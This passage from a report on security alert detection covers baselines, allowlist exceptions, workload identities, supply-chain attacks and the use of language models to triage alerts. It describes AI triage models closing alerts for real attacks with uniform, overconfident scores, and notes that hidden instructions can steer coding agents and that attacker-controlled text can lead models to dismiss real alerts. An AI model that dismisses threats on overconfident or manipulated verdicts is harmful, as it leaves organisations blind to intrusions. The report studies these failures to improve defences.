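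The median, the middle value of the past counts, would help here. With three bad afternoons out of 30, the median at 14:00 is still zero, so the theft still stands out. But legitimate work that happens on only a few days doesn't change the median either. An export that the accounts department runs on the last day of each month would raise an alert every time.

Removing intruders before learning begins would be even better, but a company that could reliably find them all would have less need for a baseline. Systems that learn continuously, such as GuardDuty, can also come to treat an intruder's activity as normal later if it goes undetected for long enough.

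An intruder who arrives after the learning period can avoid the z-score rule by reading a few tables at a time. At 14:00 the backup account can read 15 tables without exceeding a z-score of 3, so an intruder could copy all 500 in 34 afternoons. The first-seen rule for hours would catch this on the first afternoon, which is a good reason to use both rules. It would not catch an intruder who read the tables at 02:00, during the backup.

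Busy jobs leave an intruder the most room to add activity unnoticed. The configuration server from the earlier example makes 96,000 logins a day. If that number has a standard deviation of just 1 per cent, an intruder could add 2,880 logins before the total exceeded the limit, and entering 15 hosts would take only 15 logins. Counting the logins to each host separately makes the intrusion easier to detect, because each of those hosts would receive 49 logins that day instead of the usual 48. But a rule strict enough to flag one extra login would also flag the server whenever it retried a failed connection.

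An intruder who controls the configuration server can read its logs, work out how much its activity varies, and stay within that range.

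## Allowlists and verified identities

A baseline needs past activity to establish that the patching tool's Tuesday run is normal. The SOC already knows this and can add the tool to an allowlist, which suppresses alerts for activity that matches a listed source, program or account. Each entry is an exception to one or more detection rules.

### What an exception can name

An exception recognises permitted activity by one or more details in the telemetry. Each detail also matches some activity that nobody meant to permit.

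| The exception names | Example | What else it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A network address | The office gateway | Anyone whose traffic leaves through the gateway |
| A file path | A build tool's folder | Any program that someone puts in that folder |
| A hash | One version of a backup program | Harmful use of that version |
| A signer | All programs from one software company | A harmful update that the company has signed |
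| A parent process | Every program that Codex starts | Programs that Codex starts because of hidden instructions |
| An account | The patching tool's service account | Anyone who has stolen the account's password |
| A time window | Tuesdays from 22:00 to 23:00 | An intruder who is active in that hour |
| A command | The download of one file | The same download after someone has replaced the file |

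A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. A hash is therefore the strictest way to identify a program, but an exception based on one stops working when the program is updated. The exception also doesn't limit what the program does. A given version of PowerShell has the same hash whether an administrator or an intruder runs it. An exception for a signer, the company whose digital signature is on the file, keeps working after updates and takes less work to maintain, but it also covers every program the company signs in future.

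AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* describes an exception based on IP address. GuardDuty raises an alert when someone uses an AWS machine's credentials from outside AWS, which may mean that a thief has copied them. Some companies route their AWS machines' internet traffic through a gateway on their own premises, so ordinary calls also appear to come from outside. AWS suggests hiding this type of alert when the calls come from the gateway's address. The exception would also hide the alert if a thief used stolen credentials from a laptop behind the same gateway.

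Other examples from AWS use tags, labels that customers attach to their machines. One hides alerts about password guessing against a bastion host, a machine through which administrators reach the rest of a network. It identifies the host by the tag "devops", which a company might also have put on dozens of other machines. Anyone with permission to edit tags could add another machine to the exception.

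### One exception in four versions

Each detail added to an exception narrows it, because activity must match every detail listed. The Sophos case in which Codex used the Windows tool certutil to download a Python installer shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose a company's coding agents cause 100 alerts a day. Sixty are for downloads with certutil, and the other 40 are for more serious behaviour, such as reading stored passwords. Of the certutil downloads, 55 come from python.org, and a nightly job that tests the company's software on a fresh build machine causes 50 of those.

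| Version | The SOC ignores | Alerts removed | What an intruder could still do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything that the coding agent starts | 100 | Use the agent to steal passwords or install malware |
| 2 | Any certutil download that the agent starts | 60 | Download attack tools from any address |
| 3 | The agent's certutil downloads from python.org | 55 | Install Python on any machine where the agent runs, then use it for scripts |
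| 4 | This certutil command, from the nightly job, to python.org, until 31 December | 50 | Run the same command within the job, or replace the installer on python.org |

If each alert takes ten minutes, version 4 leaves eight hours and 20 minutes of work a day. Version 2 saves only another hour and 40 minutes, but it lets an intruder download tools from anywhere. Version 1 leaves no work because it suppresses every alert, including those about stored passwords, which Sophos thinks should continue no matter who causes them.

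Version 4 also needs more maintenance. If the command names the installer for Python 3.14.6, the alerts return when the job moves to the next release. The SOC could replace the version number with a wildcard, which matches any text, but it has to put it in the right place. A pattern that accepts any address containing "python.org" would also accept python.org.example.net, which belongs to someone else.

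In the Sophos case, the rule blocked the download, so an exception would both hide the alert and let the command run. The company might do better to install Python on the build machine before the job starts. The agent would then have no reason to download it, and the SOC wouldn't need an exception.

### Hiding an alert, lowering its priority and not recording the event

An exception can take effect at several points between the event and the analyst, and where it takes effect determines how much evidence remains if the exception was a mistake.

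| Choice | Does the log keep the event? | Does an alert exist? | What can an analyst do later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the priority | Yes | Yes, further down the queue | Read the alert |
| Hide the alert (GuardDuty suppression rule) | Yes | Yes, in an archive for 90 days | Search the archive |
| Raise no alert (GuardDuty trusted list) | Yes, if the company keeps its logs | No | Search the logs |
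| Don't record the event | No | No | Look for traces elsewhere |

Lowering an alert's priority preserves the most evidence, but it only helps if someone eventually reads the alert. Schonberg (2026) reports in *Alert fatigue is costing you* that nearly 1 per cent of confirmed incidents among Intezer's customers began as low-severity or informational alerts. Schonberg equates this with about 50 missed threats a year at an organisation with 450,000 alerts. If 50 is 1 per cent of the confirmed incidents, that organisation has about 5,000 a year, or 14 a day, so Intezer is presumably counting many small events, such as single phishing e-mails. Intezer also has a commercial interest in the finding, because its software investigates every alert.

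A GuardDuty suppression rule hides alerts that match its conditions by moving them straight to an archive. GuardDuty doesn't send these alerts to AWS's other security services or to the customer's own storage, and they don't start a malware scan as they otherwise might. If an intruder breaks in on 1 March and the SOC discovers it on 1 July, GuardDuty has already deleted the earliest hidden alerts, and the company may have no other copy.

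Hiding an alert can also prevent GuardDuty from raising a more important one. GuardDuty's Extended Threat Detection combines several events, which may each seem unimportant alone, into a single alert about a multi-stage attack, but AWS says it can't use hidden alerts, because they are archived. In AWS's example, a customer hides all alerts about its container clusters. GuardDuty could then miss an attack in which an intruder breaks into a container, obtains a privileged token and reaches sensitive data.

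GuardDuty creates no alert at all for activity involving an address on a trusted list, according to AWS's *Customizing threat detection with entity lists and IP address lists*. A suppression rule can be limited to one type of alert from one machine, whereas a trusted list entry contains only the address. An administrator's list also applies automatically to every account the administrator manages. Since AWS introduced entity lists in September 2025, customers have been able to list domain names as well as IP addresses, according to AWS's *Enhancing threat detection with Amazon GuardDuty new custom entity lists* (2025).

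Customers can also give GuardDuty lists of known hostile addresses. If an address is on both kinds of list, the trusted list takes precedence. Suppose a company puts a supplier's address on its trusted list, and criminals later take over the supplier's server. Even if the company then adds the address to its threat list, GuardDuty will raise no alert about it until someone removes it from the trusted list.

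An intruder with enough access could add their own address to an allowlist. Elastic's *AWS GuardDuty Detection Suppression* rule raises an alert when someone activates a new or changed IP list. It will probably cause some benign positives, because AWS requires customers to reactivate a list after every legitimate change. Elastic's summary of the rule doesn't mention the separate call that creates a suppression rule, so the SOC should monitor that call too.

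Not recording the event saves storage and permanently removes the false positive, but it removes the evidence an investigator would need. If the company stopped logging the patching tool's logons, it couldn't find out later which of the 200 servers an intruder had entered with the tool's account.

### Credentials for a single job

GitHub runs many customers' pipelines on its own machines, so a company that put those machines' addresses on a trusted list would also trust strangers' pipelines. An exception for a pipeline's account could also cover a thief using that account. Many pipelines store an AWS access key, which works from anywhere until someone cancels it, so a thief with a copy looks like the pipeline.

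Workload identity avoids the stored key. The platform that runs a program confirms which program it is, and the program receives credentials that soon expire. AWS describes how to set this up for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service:

1. A job starts and asks GitHub for an identity token.
2. GitHub creates and signs a token containing claims, which are statements about the job.
3. The job sends the token to AWS.
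4. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the conditions for a role, a set of permissions that the company has defined.
5. If the claims meet the conditions, AWS gives the job temporary credentials for that role, which by default last an hour.

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the claims. These are the most useful for recognising a job:

| Claim | What it identifies |
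|---|---|
| repository | The code project that the workflow runs from |
| ref | The branch (a line of development) or tag that triggered the run |
| workflow_ref and workflow_sha | The file that defines the workflow, and its exact version |
| run_id and run_attempt | The run, and how often someone has retried it |
| check_run_id | The job within the run |
| actor | The account that started the run |
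| runner_environment | Whether GitHub or the company provides the machine |

GitHub added check_run_id to the token in November 2025. Before that, the token did not identify the exact job, which mattered for audits when a run contained several jobs (GitHub, 2025).

AWS's sample conditions use a claim called the subject, which normally combines the repository and the branch. For example, a condition could limit the payments deployment role to jobs from the main branch of the payments repository. But if a job names a deployment environment, such as "Production", the subject contains the environment instead of the branch, so a condition on it would not by itself restrict the job to the main branch. Since February 2026, AWS (2026) has also let companies set conditions on some of GitHub's other claims.

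If a company gives up its organisation name on GitHub, someone else can register it, create a repository with the same name as one of the company's and obtain the same subject. For repositories created after 15 July 2026, GitHub includes permanent ID numbers in the subject, which a new owner can't reproduce. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

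An exception for a role with strict conditions is safer than one for a stored key, because an attacker can't get the role just by copying a password. The attacker would have to run code inside a permitted job or steal the temporary credentials before they expire.

### From a log entry to an approved change

Suppose Elastic's rule for rapid retrieval of secrets raises an alert at 14:07 because the payments deployment role has read 25 of them. The analyst needs to find out whether a genuine deployment did this. AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* warns that after a login with an identity token, the log identifies later calls by the role alone. The analyst therefore has to connect several records:

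1. The analyst opens the record of one of the reads and notes the time, the role, the source address, the session name and the ID of the temporary access key.
2. They search CloudTrail for the login that issued this key. It took place at 14:05, and the record names the payments repository and the main branch.
3. They look for the pipeline run. If the company puts the run ID in the session name, this takes one search. Otherwise they have to compare times.
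4. GitHub's record of the run shows that it started at 14:04, finished at 14:10 and deployed a particular version of the code.
5. That version leads to a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main branch. A second developer approved this one at 13:50.
6. The analyst checks whether the workflow is supposed to read these secrets. It fetches one password for each of 25 services, so the alert is a benign positive.

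The third step depends on how the company set up its pipelines. AWS's sample workflow gives every run the same session name, so two deployments at about the same time would be hard to tell apart. Gruntwork, which sells tools for managing cloud infrastructure, instead puts the user's name and the pull request number in the session name. An analyst can then go straight from the log entry to the proposed change.

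The session name is still weaker evidence than the login record. In AWS's sample, the workflow file sets the name, so hostile code in another job could use the number of an innocent pull request. The repository and branch in the login record come from a token that GitHub signed. If a job uses its first role to obtain a second, tracing the activity back to the job takes another step. AWS lets companies require a "source identity", a name that stays with the session when the role changes and that the user can't replace.

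The times are worth checking even when every name matches. The temporary key in the example lasts until 15:05, although the run finished at 14:10. If someone uses the key to read more secrets at 14:40, it has probably been stolen, and an exception that names only the role would hide the theft. The exception could instead apply only during a run, but the detection software would then need live access to GitHub's records.

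Software can perform the first five steps in seconds. The sixth is harder to automate because it requires knowing what the change was meant to do. An urgent deployment may also skip the normal review. The missing approval is then a reason to call the developer, and the call may show that the company needs a better emergency procedure.

### Separate identities for AI agents

Coding agents usually work under a developer's account, so an exception for an agent's activity also covers the developer and anyone who has stolen the developer's password. Giving the agent its own identity lets the SOC write separate rules for it.

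Microsoft offers such identities through Entra Agent ID, a part of its system for managing company accounts that is now generally available. Microsoft describes an agent identity as a special kind of service account with a permanent ID and, optionally, a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The SOC can contact the sponsor to ask about an alert. When an agent works on behalf of a user, its token names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, so a service that receives the token can tell the two apart.

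An analyst can filter the sign-in logs to show only agents or to exclude them. Microsoft's audit log, which records administrative changes, also has a field for the type of agent involved. The SOC could use these fields to apply a speed limit to people's accounts without flagging every agent that signs in, and to keep a stricter rule for agents that read passwords.

Not every log shows which identities are agents. According to Microsoft, logs of requests to Graph, the interface through which programs read Microsoft 365 data, list agents as ordinary applications or users. An analyst has to match these logs with the sign-in logs to find the agents. Microsoft also says on the same page that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default, which seems to conflict with the description of the agent field. A SOC should check its own logs before writing an exception that depends on that field.

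Microsoft's agent identities have no passwords or keys of their own. Each one comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and the blueprint holds the credentials. An administrator can use the blueprint to disable every agent of that kind at once, such as all sales assistants, but someone who steals its credentials may be able to act as any of them. Microsoft allows up to 250 agent identities per blueprint on some outside platforms and doesn't apply that limit to its own, so one theft could affect many allowlist exceptions.

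These identities also don't cover everything an agent does. If Codex runs on a laptop under the developer's Windows account, the endpoint records show that account, whatever identity the agent uses for cloud services.

### Trusted software that carried the attack

Three supply-chain attacks show how exceptions can fail even when the identity is genuine. In each attack, intruders reached their victims through software the victims already trusted.

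SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors companies' networks. In December 2020 the security company FireEye reported that intruders had put a backdoor into Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and distributed. SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. The backdoor ran inside a genuine product, in its usual folder and with a valid signature, so an exception based on any of these details would have applied to it.

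Narrower exceptions might have left some of the attack visible. FireEye found that the backdoor imitated Orion's own traffic but contacted the intruders' servers. An exception limited to SolarWinds' servers would not have covered those connections, though the SOC would still have needed a rule to flag them. The intruders also replaced legitimate tools with their own, ran those, and then restored the originals. To exclude the replacements, an exception would have had to match the tool's hash and not only its file path.

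3CX makes telephone software for companies. In March 2023, its signed desktop application began to carry malicious code. The security company SentinelOne later reported a rise in behavioural alerts about the application from 22 March, a week before CrowdStrike warned the public. Some users who discussed the early alerts on 3CX's forum thought they were false positives.

This mistake was understandable because the program was well known, its signature was valid and the alerts followed an update, as they also do when a badly written rule flags a legitimate new release. But anyone who exempted the application silenced correct alerts. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the breach to argue that AI systems need stronger evidence before they close alerts quickly. The security company Mandiant later traced the break-in at 3CX to a compromised program from another company, also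 validly signed, that a 3CX employee had installed.

The third attack took place inside genuine pipelines. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub Actions that lists the files affected by a change. More than 23,000 repositories used it. StepSecurity, which monitors pipelines, reported that the attacker had redirected the add-on's existing version labels to hostile code. Jobs that used those labels downloaded this code, which copied secrets from the build machine's memory into the job's log. In public repositories, anyone could read these logs.

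An identity check would not have revealed the change, because it shows which job ran but not whether all of the job's instructions were sound. The repository, branch and run were all genuine. The workflow_sha claim identifies the version of the company's workflow file, which was unchanged, and GitHub's list of claims has no field for the versions of add-ons. An analyst who followed the six steps would have found a real run and a properly approved change.

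StepSecurity noticed the attack because a job contacted an unexpected internet address. This supports limiting an exception to particular behaviour even when the identity is certain. The SOC could ignore the payments job's 25 expected reads and still raise an alert if the job contacts an unfamiliar server. Companies could also have avoided the hostile version by using the hash of a known safe version to specify the add-on, since the attacker could redirect a label but not a hash.

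### Owners, expiry dates and replayed attacks

A SOC that adds ten exceptions a month and removes none will have 360 after three years, some of them for jobs that no longer run. An exception can become more dangerous with time, because a cloud provider may give a released address to another customer, or an administrator may reuse an old service account for a more powerful tool.

Each exception therefore needs a reason, an expiry date and an owner, preferably someone who runs the exempted job, since they will know when it changes or ends. If the exceptions in the example expired every three months and their owners renewed a third of them, the total would settle at about 45. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 15 hours a quarter. When an exception expires, the alerts return, so it makes sense to warn the owner beforehand and to stagger the expiry dates.

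GuardDuty customers have to track the owners and expiry dates of suppression rules themselves. The form described in AWS's *Creating suppression rules in GuardDuty* has fields for a name, conditions, and an optional description and rank, but none for an owner or expiry date. The SOC can put both in the description, but it needs its own software to act on the date. AWS recommends creating rules only for alerts that have repeatedly proved false. *Deleting suppression rules in GuardDuty* suggests deleting a rule when it no longer describes expected behaviour.

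Entra handles ownership more directly. Microsoft gives each agent an owner, who handles technical administration, and a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding how long it stays in use. Workflows can automatically transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview feature that requires agents to be reconfirmed periodically and monitors inactive ones. These tools manage the agents but not the SOC's exceptions, so the SOC still has to connect the two. For example, if an administrator retires an agent, its exception should end the same day.

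Before adding an exception, the SOC can also check which past alerts it would have hidden. GuardDuty customers can do this by searching their existing alerts with the same conditions, although AWS notes that the search doesn't work for conditions with wildcards. Exceptions with wildcards need a separate test, because a mistake in a wildcard is the most likely way to make an exception too broad.

Past alerts may include no real attacks, so the SOC should also replay known attacks against each exception. Suppose it has records of 40 attack steps that normally raise alerts, including three certutil downloads from criminals' servers. To test the four versions of the Codex exception, it edits copies of the records so that the coding agent appears to have started each step within the nightly job. Version 1 hides all 40 steps, version 2 hides the three downloads, and versions 3 and 4 hide none.

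If the SOC replayed the original records unchanged, with the steps coming from an ordinary laptop and no coding agent, all four versions would pass, so the test has to place the attack inside the activity that the exception covers. The SOC should repeat the test whenever someone changes the exception or the underlying rule, and add new cases as they become known, such as a signed update that contacts an unfamiliar server or a pipeline add-on that reads the build machine's memory.

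## Ranking and triage of alerts

Even with narrow exceptions, a SOC may have more alerts than it can investigate. It can rank them so that analysts start with the most suspicious, and it can triage them by closing those that seem to need no investigation. Either step can keep the patching tool's alerts away from analysts without a standing exception for the tool. But an alert about a real intrusion can also be ranked at the bottom or closed by mistake.

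In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured both steps on the same simulated company. The study is a single-author preprint, and Canale also co-wrote the paper on behavioural twins.

### The simulated company

Canale modelled the company on Google's public descriptions of its own infrastructure. It has 200 employees, 343 devices and 166 server machines, and its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 records a day. The simulator adds attacks of 26 types. In one, an account logs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later, and in another, a service reads whole tables of user data. The attacks are scripted rather than carried out by an AI agent, so the results concern intrusions in general.

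The simulator also adds harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency privileges during an incident, backups copying large amounts of data at night, and teams launching new services. These look-alikes do not include coding agents. Both the look-alikes and the attacks are labeled, so researchers can count how many false positives the look-alikes cause. Yang and colleagues had no such labels for their real logs and could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts.

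The main comparison used ten versions of the company, each running for 36 hours. The detectors learned from the first 12 hours, and only the remaining 24 counted towards the results.

### Recall within ten false positives a day

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, so Canale compared detectors with the burden on analysts fixed at ten false positives per day. The method sorts a detector's alerts by score and goes down the list until it has counted that many false positives. Recall is the share of attacks that at least one of those alerts caught. Suppose the top of one day's list contains ten false positives and 30 alerts about attacks, and those 30 cover 14 of the day's 35 attacks. Recall at ten false positives per day is then 0.40.

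| Detector | False positives a day | Recall, all alerts | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The same rules with learned exceptions | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Baselines | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Rarity-weighted combination, no exceptions | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Rarity-weighted combination, with exceptions | 11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The correlation rules count events over a period and check them against lists such as the device inventory and the on-call rota. At ten minutes an alert, their false positives would take 718 hours a day to investigate. The software created exceptions by learning which rules harmless activity set off on each account or machine, then ignoring those combinations. This removed almost 99 per cent of the false positives but lowered recall by nine percentage points. Creating the exceptions would be harder in a real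 SOC, because analysts would have to know which activity in the learning period was harmless.

The last two detectors combine signals from the rules and the baselines, and give less weight to frequent signals. With the exceptions in place, the combination raised about a sixth as many false positives as the rules alone and found slightly more attacks.

A SOC can't choose its cut-off this way, because it doesn't know in advance which alerts are false. Canale therefore also set cut-offs on three versions of the company and applied them to the other seven. The combination with exceptions still had a recall of 0.61 and averaged 9.4 false positives a day, though it exceeded ten a day in four of the seven versions. Recall for the rules with exceptions fell to 0.43, because many of their alerts had the same score and the cut-off had to keep or drop all of them.

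The simulation also has about 35 attacks a day for 200 employees, far more than a real company would expect. Ten false positives a day may be manageable at any company, but at one with a single intrusion a year, nearly all alerts would be false positives.

### How rarity weighting works

Each time a rule matches or a baseline detects something unusual, the software records a signal with a score s between 0 and 1. It then reduces the score according to f, the number of times a day that the rule fires:

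w = s / (1 + f / 10)

Suppose the company has these three rules:

| Signal | s | f | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account reaches many servers | 0.8 | 90 | 0.08 |
| An account connects from an unknown device | 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 |
| An account reads a password file | 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 |

The software keeps a running risk r for each account or machine and updates it with every signal:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

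The software raises an alert when an account's risk is at least 0.7 and either two different rules have contributed to it or one signal weighs at least 0.5. If an intruder connects from an unknown device, the account's risk rises from 0 to 0.67. Reading a password file then raises it to 0.83, which triggers an alert because two rules have contributed. The patching tool would have to set off the many-servers rule 15 times in quick succession to reach 0.7, and even then it would not trigger an alert, because only one rule would have contributed and each signal weighs only 0.08.

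With a milder discount formula, the same combination produced 290 false positives a day instead of 30, with the same recall.

Legitimate automation can weaken this ranking by making a useful signal common. In one test, Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day, as a company might through installations, updates and developers' builds. The rule for programs never seen before then fired so often that its signals received little weight, and recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. Coding agents that install components all day could have the same effect.

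Risk also halves every six hours. If the intruder waits six hours before reading the password file, the risk from the unknown device falls to 0.33 and the total is only 0.67, so there is no alert. A longer half-life would catch this intruder but would also let harmless signals build up. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

A further version of the combination passes part of each signal's weight to linked accounts and machines, such as from a laptop to its owner. This raised recall from 0.62 to 0.81, with at most ten false positives a day, on attacks that crossed several parts of the company. The method depends on accurate ownership records. When the device inventory was missing, even the simpler combination without exceptions produced 51 false positives a day instead of 31, because an employee's account and laptop counted as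 unrelated and could both raise alerts.

Ranking alerts becomes harder as a company grows. When the number of people and the amount of traffic both increased tenfold, recall for one of the better combinations fell from 0.62 to 0.32 at a limit of ten false positives a day. The detectors could easily process the extra records, but far more harmless activity could rank above each attack, and the limit stayed the same.

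### Attack types that nobody tuned for

Canale wrote 16 of the 26 attack types before finalizing the rules and exceptions, and the other ten afterwards. On the earlier types, recall was 0.85 for the rules with exceptions and 0.90 for the rarity-weighted combination. On the later types, it was 0.22 for both.

The drop may have occurred because exceptions hid the later attacks or because the rules never covered them. The study doesn't measure the two causes separately, but its other figures suggest that missing rules were the larger one. Exceptions lowered recall across all types from 0.69 to 0.60. If the types were equally common, the later ones made up about 38 per cent of attacks. Even if every attack hidden by exceptions was of a later type, the rules without exceptions would have found only about 45 per cent of the later attacks, compared with at least 85 per cent of the earlier ones.

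The individual attack types support this reading. For six of the ten later types, either no detector caught the attacks or almost the only one that did raised 14,000 false positives a day. Three of these six types involved copying data in bulk. Canale then added baselines for the volume of data read or copied at each hour of the day, which caught 29 of the 39 bulk-copying attacks without adding false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour caught 24 and raised ten false alerts, all caused by nightly backups. Because the hourly baselines were added to fix a known gap, they don't show how well the company would detect the next new attack.

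### Real logins from Los Alamos

The same detectors did much worse on real data. Los Alamos National Laboratory has published 1.05 billion login records covering 58 days, including a red team's activity. Canale counted 169 red-team cases after a week of learning. Baselines found 37 per cent of them but raised 32,000 false positives a day. The rarity-weighted combination raised three alerts a day and found none of the cases.

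One variant did detect some red-team activity with an acceptable number of false positives, 7.5 a day. It added a signal from a neural network trained to predict which accounts and machines would normally connect. A single alert about one red-team account covered 19 of the 169 cases.

Rarity weighting failed here because the red team's logins looked like the millions of legitimate first-time logins by users to particular machines. A signal that occurs 32,000 times a day keeps about one three-thousandth of its score. In the simulation, a second signal from another log can make up for a weak first one, but the Los Alamos data comes from a single source and has no inventory or list of job roles.

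The simulation is therefore a best case, as Canale acknowledges, because every system keeps logs and the identities in them can be linked. Most companies probably fall between the simulation and Los Alamos. The recall of 0.63 has no support yet from a real company's logs, although the Los Alamos result doesn't refute combining signals, since there was little to combine. Larroche's re-tests of other detectors on data from the same laboratory were similarly discouraging.

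The detectors did not do much better in a test on more detailed data, recorded from a single real server. The version that links accounts and machines found all three labelled attacks, but it produced 109 false positives a day. No detector found any of the attacks with ten or fewer false positives a day.

### Language-model triage

After ranking alerts, a SOC can have a language model read them. Canale sent a model every alert from the rarity-weighted combination without exceptions. Each alert came with up to 25 of the records behind it and facts such as the employee's role, usual hours and on-call status. The model answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave its confidence. If it answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert.

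The test lasted a day and a half and included 73 attacks. Before triage, 65 alerts were true positives, covering 39 of the attacks, and 49 were false positives, or 32.7 a day.

| Triage | False positives a day | Of these, from look-alikes | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 16.0 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 2.0 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 12 of 39 |
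| Gemini 4, as an agent that can search the logs | 9.3 | 3.3 | 9 of 39 |

The first two models removed about 30 false positives a day, which would save five hours of work. They also removed every alert for 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that the detectors had caught. Precision rose from 57 to 88 per cent but, as with a broad exception, analysts cannot tell from the queue that attacks are missing.

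Over the day and a half, look-alikes, meaning legitimate work that resembles an attack, accounted for three of the four false positives left by the small model and four of the five left by Gemini 4. This suggests that look-alikes were harder for the models to judge than other harmless activity, though the numbers are small. Eight of the original 49 false positives concerned real attacks that had started before scoring began, so closing those was not really a success.

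Ignoring the lowest-ranked alerts would have done nearly as well as using Gemini 4. On the same data, a cut-off at ten false positives a day would have kept 41 per cent of the 73 attacks. Gemini 4 kept 37 per cent but left about seven fewer false positives a day.

Without information about identities' roles, hours and devices, the small model's overall recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21, with no reduction in false positives. Attacker-controlled text can also make a model wrongly close more real alerts.

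*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless ones. If those rates held in the earlier organisation with about 1,000 false alerts a day, the analysts' work would fall from 168 hours a day to about 46, and they would still see 97 per cent of the real alerts. Precision would rise only from about 1 to 3 per cent. The agent was more cautious about closing alerts than Canale's models, which closed about 90 per cent of false positives, but the two tests used different incidents, which may explain part of the difference.

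How much a model searches before it closes an alert may also matter. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five approaches on 1,247 alerts and found 26 attacks that all five had missed. A redesigned agent passed 23 of the 26 to analysts. It made an average of 4.8 searches or other tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always retrieved some records before reaching a final decision on an attack alert. This difference seems sensible, because ruling out an intrusion takes more evidence than the few log entries that can justify suspicion. The agent still missed seven attacks in total. Three of them met the paper's test for exact duplicates, so they may have been impossible to tell apart from harmless alerts.

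### Limiting what the model may close

Canale concluded that fixed rules should limit the model's authority before it sees an alert. The proposed system works as follows:

1. If a severe signal comes from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, the alert goes straight to an analyst.
2. If the account's or machine's combined risk is at least 0.9, the alert also goes to an analyst, and the model is not consulted.
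3. The model reads the remaining alerts, but can close one only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

A tested version of this system also used the exceptions and the links between accounts and machines. The detectors caught 127 of 209 attacks across three simulated companies. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answers, and only the other 25 depended on them. With Gemini 4 as the model, false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and each of the 25 attacks kept at least one alert.

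The model still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Each of those attacks had raised other alerts on linked accounts or machines, so none was missed entirely. An intrusion that raised only one alert would not have this protection. Four attacks were missed entirely in three further companies, which were generated after the design was final.

Most of the gain came from better alerts, and only part of it from the limits. On one of the simulated companies, Gemini 4 kept 37 per cent of attacks when it read alerts from the simpler combination and 67 per cent in the full system, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. When Canale removed the limits but kept the better alerts, the model lost four attacks across the first three companies and left 2.5 fewer false positives a day. Saving analysts 25 minutes a day seems too small a benefit to justify losing four attacks in about four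 and a half days.

The confidence limit also works only if the model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Small models that Canale trained for the task gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so the third rule never stopped them. One of them closed every alert for 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. Limits on triage also cannot recover attacks that the detectors miss. The whole system found 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types, but only 14 of 81 attacks of the ten later types.

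When the model can respond to attacks as well as close alerts, it again blocks some legitimate work. In a simulation, automatic isolation contained 17 attacks, typically within nine minutes, while analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 but typically took 29 minutes. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity that looked like an attack, such as an engineer dealing with an incident.

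### Analysts' reliance on AI verdicts

A SOC can instead let the model recommend a verdict and leave the decision to an analyst. This protects against the model's mistakes only if analysts are willing to disagree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

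One unverified figure is that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without its advice. It comes from the summary line of an article on the Russian site SecurityLab by Antipov (2026), *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*. The line gives no study, number of analysts or type of alert, and the original research could not be traced.

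The closest controlled evidence concerns phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) compared analysts who used an AI agent to check user-reported e-mails with a control group. Analysts who used the agent were less diligent about e-mails it judged harmless, and agreed with it much more often than the control group did, but they remained just as diligent about e-mails it judged malicious. The paper calls this a sensible use of time and recommends automatically closing the e-mails the agent judges harmless, since analysts add little by looking at them.

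That advice is reasonable if the agent rarely clears a malicious e-mail. If an agent made as many mistakes as the models in Canale's simulation, the same behaviour would leave many attacks undetected, whether or not an analyst formally approved each closure. The trial also provides little evidence about intrusion alerts, which may take far longer to check than an e-mail.

Analysts sometimes overrule an AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC and reports seven tickets on which the assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts. In all seven, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In one, the assistant was clearly wrong because it had treated a malware sample cited in the alert's reference section as if it were on the computer. The other six could reasonably have been judged either way. The paper takes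 the analysts' correction of the clear mistake as evidence that they did not trust the assistant blindly. But the correction shows only that they would reject a false alarm, which saves them work. It doesn't show that they would reject a false "safe" verdict, which would mean starting an investigation that the assistant had just said was unnecessary.

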